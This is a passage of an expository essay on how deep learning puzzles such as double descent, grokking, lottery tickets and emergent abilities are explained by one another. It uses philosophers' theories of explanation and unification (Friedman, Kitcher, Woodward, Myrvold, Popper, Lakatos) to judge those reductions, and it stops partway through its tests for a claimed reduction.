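# When Explaining One Deep Learning Puzzle by Another Counts as Progress

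## Four deep learning puzzles and the claims that link them

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks with many layers. Its practice has advanced faster than its theory, and its best-known unexpected behaviours include double descent, grokking, lottery tickets and emergent abilities. Researchers often explain one such behaviour by another. For instance, some hold that grokking and double descent are the same thing, and others that emergent abilities come from the way people score the models. A reduction is a claim that one puzzling phenomenon is an instance, a consequence or an artifact of another.

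Many papers study these puzzles. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, counted 7,272 citations to the papers that introduced double descent, grokking and lottery tickets. At NeurIPS 2024, one of the field's main conferences, 149 accepted papers used at least one of those names.

### How a network learns

A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label. Its parameters determine what it computes. They are a large set of adjustable numbers, most of them weights on the connections between the network's units. The parameters start from random values, called the initialization, and are then trained on examples with known answers, called the training data. An optimizer, usually some form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), computes the loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse,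 and slightly changes every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. Each such update is a step, and a full pass through the training data is an epoch.

Researchers want a network to generalize, meaning that it does well on examples it was not trained on. To measure generalization, they set some examples aside as test data, or as validation data if they consult them during training. They may report the loss on these examples or the accuracy, which is the share of answers that are right. Loss can fall while accuracy stays the same, as when a network gives the right answer a higher probability but still ranks a wrong one first.

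A network overfits when it fits the accidents of its training data, such as mislabelled examples, and so does worse on test data. Weight decay, a common guard against overfitting, shrinks all the weights slightly toward zero at each training step, so a weight stays large only if the training data keep pushing it away from zero. Pruning deletes weights, typically the smallest, usually so that a trained network needs less memory and computation.

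### Double descent

According to textbook statistics, a model with too few parameters misses the pattern in the data, and a model with too many fits the noise. A plot of test error against the number of parameters should therefore be U-shaped, with the best model at the bottom. On this view, a model with no training error has overfit and will probably predict new data badly.

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, extended the curve to larger models. One of their experiments used 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and a very simple model, in effect a two-layer network in which the first layer keeps its random values and only the second is trained. As they increased the number of random features in the first layer, test error followed the U and rose to a peak where the number of features equalled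 the number of examples. The model was useless as a classifier at this point, which is called the interpolation threshold because it is the smallest size at which the model can fit its training data exactly. With still more features, the error fell again, to below the bottom of the U. Fully connected networks and random forests (averages of many decision trees) gave curves of the same shape.

Belkin and colleagues also proposed a reason. Past the threshold, many settings of the coefficients fit the data exactly, and their procedure picks the one with the smallest norm, or overall size. A larger model has more such settings, including smoother ones. In a toy example with 10 data points, going from 40 features to 4,000 cut the scaled norm from about 695 to about 159.

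Modern deep networks show the effect too. *Deep Double Descent* (2019) describes it in ResNet18, an image classifier, trained on small photographs with 15% of the labels deliberately wrong. As the layers widened, test error peaked around the size at which the network could just fit the training set, a pattern called model-wise double descent. In a commentary on this work, *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"* (2019), Evan Hubinger drew attention to epoch-wise double descent, in which the network's size stays fixed and test error falls, rises and falls again as training continues. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the curve back to some three decades before Belkin and colleagues named it, and shows it in a linear model.

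### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, found a setting in which it helps to keep training a network long after it has fitted its data perfectly. Beforehand, such training looks like a waste of computing power, and practitioners often stop once validation results stop improving. The network had to fill in the blanks of a table. For division modulo 97, for example, it was trained on half of all the equations of the form "a divided by b equals c" and had to supply the answers to the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing indicated that 5 comes after 4. The network was a small transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with two layers and about 400,000 parameters.

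Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy barely rose until 100,000 steps, then climbed to near-perfect at close to a million. Power and colleagues named this late rise grokking. They ran that experiment without weight decay to emphasize how late generalization can begin. In other runs, they found that weight decay more than halved the amount of data the network needed, compared with most other changes they tried.

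The delay also grew steeply as the training data shrank. On a task of composing permutations of five objects, when the network trained on 25 to 30% of the table, removing a further 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40 to 50%. On some tables the network never generalized within the allotted steps. For the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it memorized its examples but failed to generalize even when trained on 95% of the table.

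### Lottery tickets

Pruning can remove more than 90% of a trained network's weights without harming its accuracy, so why train the large network at all? The standard answer was that small, sparse networks are hard to train from scratch. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) found sparse networks that could be trained well from scratch. They trained a network, pruned its smallest weights, reset each surviving weight to its initial value, and trained what was left. In most experiments they repeated this cycle many times, pruning a little more each round.

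In a network of 266,000 weights trained on MNIST, a subnetwork that kept 21.1% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% earlier than the full network. One that kept only 3.6% still performed about as well as the full network. Frankle and Carbin call such a subnetwork a winning ticket. As a control, they kept the ticket's connections but replaced its starting values with new random ones. At the 21% size, the original ticket reached its lowest validation loss 2.51 times faster than the control and was half a percentage point more accurate. The result therefore depended on the starting values as well as the connections.

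Frankle and Carbin's paper makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a dense, randomly initialized network contains a subnetwork that can match its accuracy in no more training steps when trained alone from its original starting values. The lottery ticket conjecture adds a causal explanation, which is that SGD finds and trains a well-initialized subset of the weights, and that large networks are easier to train because they contain more candidate subsets. The paper labels the conjecture "untested".

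### Emergent abilities

Language models, which learn to predict text, improve with scale in a regular way. Scaling laws are smooth curves that relate a model's loss to its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. Researchers had fitted these curves over more than seven orders of magnitude, so it was natural to expect that performance on particular tasks would be as easy to extrapolate.

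In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected examples of abilities that small models lack and larger ones have, which they call emergent. In a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero, and performance jumped at 13 billion parameters. The performance of Google's LaMDA jumped on the same test at 68 billion. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, models of around 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models of 70 to 280 billion did much better.

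Extrapolation could mislead, as results on Word in Context, a test of word meanings, show. Even the largest GPT-3 model scored at chance when its prompt held a single worked example. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters without the architectural changes they had suggested.

### What "A is really B" can mean

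Double descent, grokking and emergent abilities are all shapes of a curve plotted against size, training time or both, so it is natural to compare them. But people who say that one "is really" another may mean quite different things. They may mean only that the two look alike, or that a single description fits both. They may instead mean that one can be derived from the other or from something simpler, or that the same mechanism produces both, with the same parts interacting inside the network or its training.

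The weakest claim linking two puzzles is that they resemble each other. Power and colleagues noticed a second descent in the validation loss of their grokking runs, but wrote that grokking "might be distinct" from double descent because the second descent came so long after the network had fitted its data and accuracy never dipped. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, rely on one similarity to make a link with emergent abilities. They mixed modular addition with a pure memorization task, and validation performance stayed near zero until the model was about 1,570 times larger than the one that sufficed for addition alone. This reminded them of emergent abilities, and they suggest that language models, which must also memorize facts while learning rules, may show sudden abilities partly for that reason.

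A shared description covers both phenomena with one set of terms. In *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023) treat training as the learning of patterns at different speeds: a fast rule of thumb that works on new data, a somewhat slower pattern that mostly fits the training set, and a slow one that generalizes well. They turn a double descent curve into a grokking curve by changing only how much of the data the rule of thumb and the slow pattern can account for. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) instead measures the effective number of parameters a model uses on a given set of inputs. In both double descent and grokking, this number diverges between training and test inputs. Two phenomena can share a description and still have different causes, just as a bell curve fits both people's heights and a telescope's errors.

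A derivation shows that a phenomenon follows from stated assumptions. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that grokking occurs in ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. *Divergence at the Interpolation Threshold* (Schaeffer, Robertson and colleagues, 2023) derives double descent using only linear regression and a standard matrix factorization. For grokking in neural networks, *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) derives two phases of training. A fast phase fits the data while leaving the internal features nearly unchanged, and a slow phase then moves to a solution with learned features.

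Some reductions are dissolutions, which aim to remove a puzzle by showing that a choice of metric or axis produced it. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) assumes that the probability of getting each token (a word or piece of a word) right rises smoothly with model size, and shows that a score requiring a whole string of correct tokens will then seem to jump. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) makes a related claim about trees, boosting (models that add trees one after another) and linear regression. It argues that the double descent curve is two ordinary curves joined end to end, because the experimenter switches from one way of adding parameters to another partway along the axis.

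Claims about mechanism are the most numerous. Unlike claims of likeness, they imply that changing the supposed cause should change the effect. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, trace grokking to the weight norm, the overall size of the parameters. Training loss is L-shaped when plotted against weight norm, while test loss is U-shaped, so a network can fit its training data at weight norms where its test loss is still high. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, instead attribute grokking to a late shift from lazy training, in which the network fits the data while its internal features barely change, to rich training, in which it learns new features. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) adopts this account and calls grokking a special case of a network badly initialized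 in the lazy regime.

Huang and colleagues trace the cause to competition between circuits, parts of the network that carry out identifiable computations. Some circuits memorize and others generalize, and the balance between them depends on model size and the amount of data. They took the idea from a 2023 account of grokking by Varma and colleagues and extended it to double descent and emergent abilities. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, instead divide the network into an encoder that builds internal representations and a final layer that maps them to labels. They attribute both grokking and epoch-wise double descent to changes in the relative speeds at which the two learn.

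These claims use lottery tickets as the explanation. Frankle and Carbin conjectured that lottery tickets explain why large networks train well. Hubinger guessed that they also explain double descent, because past the interpolation threshold SGD "gets to just focus on the winning tickets" (quoted in *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*). *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking* (2023) connects them with grokking through the network's inner structure.

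The table lists the main claims by year. The last column gives the kind of link claimed, whether or not the evidence supports it.

| Source | Year | What needs explaining | What it is said to reduce to | Kind of link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankle and Carbin | 2018 | Large networks train well | A larger stock of winning tickets | Mechanism (conjecture) |
| Hubinger | 2019 | Double descent | SGD concentrating on winning tickets | Mechanism (guess) |
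| Liu and colleagues | 2022 | Grokking | Training and test loss that depend differently on weight norm | Mechanism |
| Davies and colleagues | 2023 | Grokking and double descent | Patterns learned at different speeds | Shared description |
| Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo | 2023 | Emergent abilities | The researcher's choice of metric | Derivation (dissolution) |
| Curth and colleagues | 2023 | Double descent outside neural networks | A switch between two ways of adding parameters | Derivation (dissolution) |
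| Schaeffer, Robertson and colleagues | 2023 | Double descent | Properties of linear regression | Derivation |
| Kumar and colleagues | 2023 | Grokking | A late move from lazy to rich training | Mechanism |
| *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking* | 2023 | Grokking | Inner network structure, linked to lottery tickets | Mechanism |
| Huang and colleagues | 2024 | Grokking, double descent and emergent abilities | Competition between memorizing and generalizing circuits | Mechanism; partly likeness for emergent abilities |
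| *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* | 2024 | Double descent and grokking | Effective parameters that diverge between training and test inputs | Shared description |
| *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* | 2025 | Grokking | A poor initialization in the lazy regime | Mechanism |
| *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* | 2025 | Grokking | Fast fitting, then slow drift to a solution with learned features | Derivation |
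| *To Grok Grokking* | 2026 | Grokking | Properties of ridge regression | Derivation |
| Chou and colleagues | 2026 | Grokking and epoch-wise double descent | Encoder and final layer learning at different speeds | Mechanism |

This list is incomplete. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) mentions other claims, including an account by Borkar that traces double descent and grokking to two dynamics of SGD running on different timescales. Some of the claims are compatible. Kumar and colleagues regard theirs as agreeing with that of Davies and colleagues, though they reject explanations that rest on a shrinking weight norm. Some researchers deny outright that grokking and double descent are linked. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) assigns the two to different universality classes, which physicists use to group abrupt transitions by their behavior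 near the critical point.

Several entries in the fourth column, such as winning tickets, are themselves poorly understood, so a reduction may replace one puzzle with another. The philosopher Michael Friedman raised this difficulty about scientific explanation in general.

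## How replacing one unexplained fact with another can add understanding

In *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, Friedman (1974) set out to answer an old argument that science cannot explain anything. According to this argument, scientists account for one fact by a second, and for the second by a third, until they reach basic facts that nobody has explained, so they have only moved the puzzlement.

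The standard reply is that people explain facts one at a time, and that a fact can explain another without having an explanation of its own. Physicists explain the properties of matter by the behaviour of fundamental particles, and these explanations work even though nobody can say why the particles behave as they do. Friedman agreed but thought this reply incomplete. If an explanation only replaces one puzzling fact with another, a critic can fairly ask how our overall understanding has grown.

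The familiarity of the new fact does not contribute to understanding. Physicists explain the reflection and refraction of light, which everyone has seen, by electromagnetic waves, which are much less familiar. And most people use a refrigerator every day without understanding why it works. A derivation of double descent from linear regression may feel satisfying because every statistician knows linear regression, but on Friedman's view that familiarity adds no understanding.

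### Fewer facts to accept

Friedman's own reply uses the example of the kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as a collection of molecules that obey the laws of mechanics. Physicists can use this theory to derive the Boyle–Charles law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. If they could derive nothing else, he wrote, they would have "replaced one brute fact with another". But the same laws of mechanics also yield Graham's law, on how fast gases diffuse, and, within limits, how much heat it takes to warm a gas. Physicists once had to accept these three facts separately, and now they need only accept that molecules obey the laws of mechanics. Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Galileo's law of falling bodies follow from mechanics too.

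Understanding grows when we have fewer independent facts to accept. Some basic facts always remain, and they may be as strange as those of quantum mechanics. We therefore can't judge a reduction by looking only at the two phenomena it links. If a researcher explains grokking by a new, unexplained property of networks, and nothing else follows from that property, the number of unexplained facts stays the same. If grokking followed from double descent, which is already one of those facts, the number would fall by one. But there is no gain if the derivation needs a new assumption for every fact it removes. Double descent alone does not imply that validation accuracy will stay low for 100,000 steps. If the only reason to assume such a long delay is that grokking has one, we still have two facts to accept.

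Counting facts is harder than it looks. The sentence "gases obey the Boyle–Charles law and planets obey Kepler's laws" is a single statement that implies both laws but explains neither. Its being equivalent to a pair of statements doesn't show that it is really two laws, because every law is equivalent to such a pair. If P is any consequence of a law S, then S is equivalent to "P" together with "if P, then S".

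Friedman dealt with this by asking what grounds people have for each statement. Two statements are independently acceptable if there are sufficient grounds for accepting one that are not also sufficient grounds for accepting the other. Measurements of gases support the Boyle–Charles law but have no bearing on Kepler's laws, so a sentence combining them counts as two laws. But if the only reason to accept "if P, then S" is that S is true, splitting S into this pair does not make it two laws.

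Friedman uses this notion to define explanation. For a candidate law, he considers the consequences that scientists could accept on other grounds and counts the fewest laws needed to state them all, allowing only laws that do not split into independently acceptable parts. The candidate explains these consequences if adding it reduces this number. Newton's mechanics passes this test because it replaces the separate laws for gases, planets and falling bodies. The conjunction of Boyle's law and Graham's law does not explain its consequences, since they take two laws to state with or without it. Friedman later loosened the definition slightly so that attaching an irrelevant law to a good explanation would not disqualify it.

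A common name can group two findings without adding evidence for either. Someone might call grokking and epoch-wise double descent two forms of "delayed generalization", but the grounds for believing in each are still the separate experiments that found them.

In 1976 the philosopher Philip Kitcher showed that Friedman's definition has technical problems, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*. One problem is that some explanations need two separately supported laws together. Neither law is enough alone, and their conjunction reduces nothing by Friedman's count. Even Friedman's own example may have this problem, since "the laws of mechanics" are several laws and physicists may have separate grounds for each.

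Kitcher kept the idea of unification but counted patterns of argument instead of laws. An argument pattern is a template with blanks and rules for filling them in. He held that the best system of explanations derives the most conclusions from the fewest and strictest patterns. He used this to show why a flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow but the shadow does not explain the height, even though one can calculate either from the other. People already derive the sizes of objects from how those objects came into being and what has happened to them since. A second pattern that derives sizes from shadows would add to the list of patterns without adding any conclusions. It could not replace the existing pattern either, because many objects cast no shadow.

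### Why fewer facts may not be enough

This treatment of the flagpole does not carry over to every case. Using Newton's laws, an astronomer can calculate the planets' positions next year from their positions now, or the reverse. Eric Barnes pointed out in 1992 that the two calculations use the same laws and the same kinds of information, so they are equally unified. Yet people ordinarily think the present explains the future, not the other way around. A similar problem arises in deep learning whenever two quantities change together during training. An equation that links a network's weight norm to its test loss can be solved for either one, and the equation alone does not show which is the cause.

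Gijsbers (2007) went further in *Why Unification Is Neither Necessary Nor Sufficient for Explanation* and argued for both claims in the title. He found that Kitcher's criterion allows every proposition to explain itself. Relabelling comes close to this in practice, as when someone says that a network grokked because it generalized late. He also argued that unification is not sufficient for explanation because neither Kitcher's theory nor a later one by Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert can handle asymmetries like that of the flagpole. Unification might not be necessary either. If a training run fails because a programming error shuffled the labels, the error explains the failure, whether or not it explains anything else.

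Shaffer (2020), in *Unification and the Myth of Purely Reductive Understanding*, denied that Friedman had answered the old argument. A short list of basic facts may be incomprehensible. Attributing everything that happens to a single inscrutable power, for example, would be very economical but would help nobody understand anything. String theory has fewer basic principles than general relativity and quantum mechanics, the two theories it is meant to unify, but Shaffer considers its concepts harder to grasp. His most extreme case is a set of contradictory axioms. Because every statement follows from a contradiction, these axioms would imply everything scientists believe without explaining any of it.

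Shaffer therefore distinguishes reductive understanding, which comes from deriving many facts from few, from semantic understanding, which comes from grasping what the basic terms mean. He accepts Friedman's point that the basic facts may be unfamiliar. Physicists found quantum mechanics strange and still learned what its terms mean. But he thinks a reduction explains nothing until people have at least some grasp of its basic terms. In deep learning, this applies to terms such as "feature", "circuit" and "simplicity". If a researcher explains grokking by a preference for simple solutions, but can judge how simple a solution is only by whether it generalizes, the explanation is no clearer than the fact it was meant to explain.

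Shaffer's other main objection is that nobody could carry out the comparison that Friedman and Kitcher require. To find the simplest system for all scientific beliefs, people would have to compare an enormous number of possible systems and check each for contradictions, which would take far too long even for small sets of beliefs. This is a serious problem for a general theory of explanation, but it matters less to someone comparing two accounts of grokking, who can feasibly list what each account assumes and what follows from it. Shaffer recommends local comparisons of this kind.

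### What would have happened otherwise

The philosopher James Woodward bases explanation on causes rather than on counting facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), he holds that C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probability of E. An intervention is a change to C that can affect E only through C. Randomized experiments are the standard example. On his account, an explanation combines a true causal generalization, such as a formula that gives E for each value of C, with the actual value of C. Together, these must let us derive both what happened and what would have happened if C had been different.

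The encyclopedia's example is a long, straight, evenly charged wire. The strength of the electric field around it is λ/(2πε₀r), where λ is the charge per unit of length, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. A physicist can derive this formula from the shape of the wire and Coulomb's law, which gives the force between charges. The physicist can use the same method to work out what the field would be if someone bent the wire into a loop or flattened it into a sheet. The explanation doesn't mention the wire's colour, because painting the wire would not change the field.

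This requirement also excludes derivations that are valid but irrelevant. Men who take birth control pills do not become pregnant, so we can deduce that a particular man who takes them will not. But the pills do not explain this, because he would not have become pregnant without them either. The requirement also resolves the flagpole problem, because lengthening the pole lengthens the shadow, but lengthening the shadow by lowering the lamp does not change the pole's height.

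On Woodward's account, an unexplained fact can add understanding by showing what to change to get a different result. Frankle and Carbin showed that a winning ticket's starting values matter by randomizing them again, although they did not know what was good about the original values. Their experiment did not vary the number of potential tickets, so it did not show whether large networks train well because they contain more of them.

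Explanations of this kind are better when their generalizations hold more widely. Under Hooke's law, a spring's force is proportional to how far it is stretched, but the law fails once the spring is stretched too far. Newton's law of gravitation holds much more widely, across a large range of masses and distances, but it also fails where the effects of general relativity become important. A formula for how weight decay changes the time to grokking might hold only for small transformers that learn modular arithmetic, but it would still explain those cases. Woodward's account allows for non-causal explanations, such as purely mathematical ones, but does not try to cover them.

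### When unification counts as evidence

An explanation that would unify two phenomena may still be false. In *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification*, Myrvold (2003) argued that the unification can be a reason to believe the explanation, provided that the explanation makes each phenomenon informative about the other.

In a Bayesian account, a probability between 0 and 1 represents how strongly someone has reason to believe a statement. The probability of a hypothesis before the evidence comes in is its prior, and Bayes' theorem gives the new probability afterwards. Myrvold measures how much information a statement p gives about another statement q, against background knowledge b, as

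I(q, p | b) = log₂ [ Pr(q | p & b) / Pr(q | b) ].

The numerator is the probability of q for someone who knows p, and the denominator is its probability for someone who does not. The result is in bits. It is zero if learning p makes no difference to q, and one bit if learning p doubles the probability of q. The degree to which a hypothesis h unifies two phenomena is the amount of information they give about each other if h is true, minus the amount they give without that assumption:

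U(p₁, p₂; h | b) = I(p₁, p₂ | h & b) − I(p₁, p₂ | b).

Myrvold then proved that the support two pieces of evidence together give to h equals the support from the first alone, plus the support from the second alone, plus U. This follows from Bayes' theorem, so it does not depend on assuming that nature is simple.

He illustrated the idea with Mars. Seen from Earth, Mars takes about 1.88 years to go once around the sky, and about every 2.14 years it appears to move backwards for a while. In the basic version of Ptolemy's system, which has the Earth near the centre, Mars moves on a small circle whose centre travels along a larger one. The speeds of the two motions are independent, so an astronomer cannot work out the second figure from the first. In Copernicus's system, Mars appears to reverse when the Earth overtakes it. The Earth takes one year to go around the sun, so the time between overtakings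 is 1.88 / (1.88 − 1), or about 2.14 years, and an astronomer can calculate either figure from the other.

Ptolemy's full system also gets the second figure right, because he tied the motion on the small circles to that of the sun, so it gains as much from the agreement as Copernicus's system does. But the tie is an extra assumption that nobody had reason to expect, so the full system starts with a much lower prior than the basic one. Karl Popper made a similar complaint about ad hoc hypotheses. Adding an assumption to a theory of grokking just so that it will cover double descent lowers the theory's prior in the same way.

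To illustrate the measure with invented numbers, suppose the hypothesis H, that a single process causes both grokking and epoch-wise double descent, has a prior probability of 0.1. An experimenter changes one training setting and checks whether grokking comes earlier (result A) and whether the second descent in test error comes earlier (result B). Each result has a probability of 0.5 whether or not H is true, so neither result alone changes the probability of H.

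If H is true, however, A and B tend to occur together, and the probability of getting both is 0.45. If H is false they are unrelated, and the probability of both is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Suppose that the experimenter finds both. By Bayes' theorem, the new probability of H is

(0.1 × 0.45) / (0.1 × 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.25) = 0.045 / 0.27 ≈ 0.17.

Myrvold's measure gives the same answer. If H is true, A and B give log₂(0.45/0.25), or about 0.85 bits, of information about each other. Without assuming H, the probability of both is 0.27, so they give log₂(0.27/0.25), or about 0.11 bits. The difference of about 0.74 bits equals the total support for H, log₂(0.167/0.1), so all of the support comes from unification.

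The table shows what happens to belief in H, starting from 0.1, when the assumptions or the results are different.

| Probability of both results if H is true | Probability of both if H is false | What the experimenter finds | New probability of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.25 | A and B | 0.17 |
| 0.45 | 0.25 | A without B | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | A and B | 0.10 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | A and B | 0.10 |

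If H implies that results A and B occur together, finding A without B is strong evidence against H. If the probability of both is 0.25 whether or not H is true, H has no bearing on whether they occur together, and the results do not change our belief in H. This is true of a relabelling. Our belief also does not change if the results would occur together whether or not H is true. For instance, we might expect a higher learning rate to speed up almost everything in training, so seeing it speed up both grokking and the second descent would not be evidence of a common cause.

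The rise from 0.10 to 0.17 is small, but such evidence accumulates. If the experimenter repeats the test with other settings, and the outcomes are independent given that H is true and given that it is false, each further success multiplies the odds on H by 1.8. After four successes in total, the probability is about 0.54.

A bare conjunction gains nothing from unification on this measure either. Given that A and B are both true, each has a probability of 1, so learning one cannot raise the probability of the other. For the same reason, Myrvold applies the measure to hypotheses that still have some numbers left open. Once every number is filled in, a model may entail all the data, and then no piece of data adds information about another. A model unifies two phenomena if the numbers that fit one also fix the other. The nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell was especially impressed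 when scientists adjusted a hypothesis to one class of facts and then found that it fitted a different class. A model of training would unify grokking and double descent if, after being adjusted only to grokking runs, it gave the right position for a double descent peak. A model with a separate set of adjustable numbers for each kind of curve can fit both without unifying them.

In *On the Evidential Import of Unification*, Myrvold (2016) later contrasted this with unification by common origin, in which a hypothesis traces several phenomena to one source. He concluded that only the informational kind adds support, and that positing a common origin is at best of limited use as a rule of thumb. So the claim that grokking and double descent "both come from the same underlying dynamics" is not more credible just because it names one source for both. It has to imply something about how they vary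 together.

Several philosophers think Myrvold's measure misses something. Marc Lange objected that two unrelated theories could count as unified if they were simply joined together. Thomas Blanchard compared a hypothesis that gives a real common explanation of a correlation with one on which the correlation simply continues by chance. Both make the correlated results informative about each other, so both gain equally by Myrvold's measure. Blanchard's remedy was to give the explanatory hypothesis a higher prior. The objection shows why Woodward's requirement is still needed. Evidence that grokking and double descent shift together supports every hypothesis that implies they do, even one that gives no reason why. To find the reason, researchers have to intervene on possible causes.

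### Surprise and rival accounts

Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid (2025) argue in *Unification and Surprise* that common origins can add support after all. Myrvold considers only evidence that a theory could predict or rule out, but they also consider the fact that somebody found a unified theory that fits the data. If nobody had reason to expect such a theory to exist, its discovery is surprising, and one good explanation is that the true theory is unified.

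How much support this gives depends on how easily a unified theory could fit the data by luck. Let t be the prior probability that the true theory is unified, and let s be the probability that some unified theory would fit the existing data even if the true theory is not unified. After someone finds a unified theory that fits, the probability that the true theory is unified becomes

t / [t + (1 − t) × s].

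The paper's toy example has one unified theory and nine others. The unified theory gets twice the weight of each of the others, so t is 2/11, or about 0.18. If s is 1, a unified theory was bound to turn up, so finding one doesn't change the probability that the true theory is unified. If s is 0.1, finding one raises that probability to about 0.69. Castellani and colleagues then allow for the chance that a second unified theory also fits, which gives the one already found a 0.66 probability of being true.

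Sometimes physicists can estimate s. Grand unified theories treat three of the forces of particle physics as aspects of a single force. Only about 3% of the possible collections of particles would fit such a theory, and the known particles do. On the paper's figures, this raises the probability of grand unification from 0.03 to 0.49. Conspiracy theories are at the other extreme. They connect many events, but the people who construct them have so much freedom that they could connect almost any events, so s is close to 1 and the connections are no evidence for the theory. The paper gives the spread of the Indo-European languages as a scholarly example. Some researchers linked it to the expansion of farming from Anatolia, and others to horse riding on the steppe. Genetic evidence has since cast doubt on both accounts. Castellani and colleagues suggest that the evidence had been loose enough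 for a careful scholar to construct a unified story in any case.

Nobody has measured s for theories of deep learning, but there is reason to think it is high for grokking and double descent. At least five accounts cover both, including those of Davies and colleagues and Chou and colleagues. To the extent that these accounts are rivals, at most one is right, so a unified account can fit the curves without being true. Another account that fits the same curves would therefore not be very surprising, and the case for it would have to come from predictions that differ from those of the existing accounts.

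## Six tests for a claimed reduction

Anyone can protect a theory from a bad result by adding an assumption. Karl Popper conceded in *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1935), that logic alone cannot prevent this. He proposed that scientists accept an added assumption only if it makes the whole theory easier to refute, so that it "prohibits more" than before.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes a case Popper approved of. Early in the nineteenth century, astronomers noticed that Uranus was straying from the path Newton's mechanics predicted. They supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, calculated where that planet must be, and found Neptune in 1846. The assumption was risky because they might have found nothing there.

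Popper's example of a bad assumption turned out to be less clear. Michelson and Morley had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists then thought carried light. FitzGerald and Lorentz suggested that moving objects shrink along their direction of motion by just enough to hide the effect. Popper wrote that this hypothesis had "no falsifiable consequences", a remark that Jeffares and van der Schaar quote. In a later footnote, he called the remark a mistake and credited the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum with the correction. The hypothesis was testable, though less so than Einstein's special relativity, and Popper now took it to show that assumptions can be ad hoc to different degrees.

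The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, judged series of theories rather than single ones, since researchers often revise a theory instead of dropping it. A series is progressive if each revision predicts some unexpected fact and some of these predictions come true, and degenerating otherwise. He held that a theory explains a known fact scientifically, rather than relabelling it by reinterpreting words, only if it also explains a new fact.

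Lakatos was more forgiving than Popper. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* recounts, astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit disagreed with Newton's mechanics, and Lakatos thought they were right to keep the theory until Einstein offered a better one. He also thought a degenerating line of research could recover. A reduction that does badly today may therefore still be worth working on, even if there isn't yet good reason to believe it.

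### A theory of prime numbers

Jeffares and van der Schaar apply Popper's complaint to deep learning. A narrow ad hoc hypothesis, as they define it, fits the setting of one phenomenon so closely that it has no reliable implications elsewhere. A broad explanatory theory concerns some general aspect of deep learning, such as optimization or the effect of scale, and researchers can use a strange phenomenon to refine or refute it. Double descent, for instance, led researchers to reconsider the textbook U-shaped curve and the resulting advice to stop enlarging a model once its test error starts to rise. Jeffares and van der Schaar admit that placing an explanation between these two extremes is partly subjective.

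They argue that double descent, grokking and lottery tickets rarely trouble people who build real systems, so explaining one of them in isolation may be no more useful than solving a puzzle. The phenomena are still valuable as extreme cases for testing broad theories.

To show how easy it is to produce a narrow hypothesis, they made up a theory that hidden arithmetic symmetries in the training data lead the optimizer to favour prime-valued weights, and that test accuracy jumps when the density of primes changes. They trained networks in a published double descent setup and in Power and colleagues' grokking setup, rounded every parameter to a whole number, and counted the primes. Averaged over 10 random seeds, the count tracked test performance in both cases, although computing it required no test labels.

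An appendix gives the real reason. Neither 0 nor 1 is prime, so a weight must reach about 1.5 before it rounds to a prime. In the grokking runs, most weights start far below 1.5 and grow later in training, as test accuracy improves. In the double descent runs, the total also depends on the number of parameters, which increases along the axis. Someone who had seen only the curves could still discredit the theory by asking six questions.

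### Measurement: does the puzzle survive another metric or axis?

The first test is whether the puzzle depends on how the results are plotted, since a puzzle produced by a plotting choice doesn't need a deep explanation. A researcher can plot the same runs with a different score, such as loss instead of accuracy, or against a different quantity, such as computing power instead of steps, and see whether anything surprising remains. In Power and colleagues' main experiment, the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing looks shorter on a logarithmic axis than on a linear one, but on either axis the network took about a thousand times as long to generalize as to fit the data.

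If the surprise disappears, the claim may be a dissolution. But a researcher could try one metric after another until a curve comes out smooth. A curve can also be smooth because the metric is insensitive to what matters. For example, giving a model partial credit for each digit of a sum may smooth the curve, but it doesn't help people who need the whole sum to be right.

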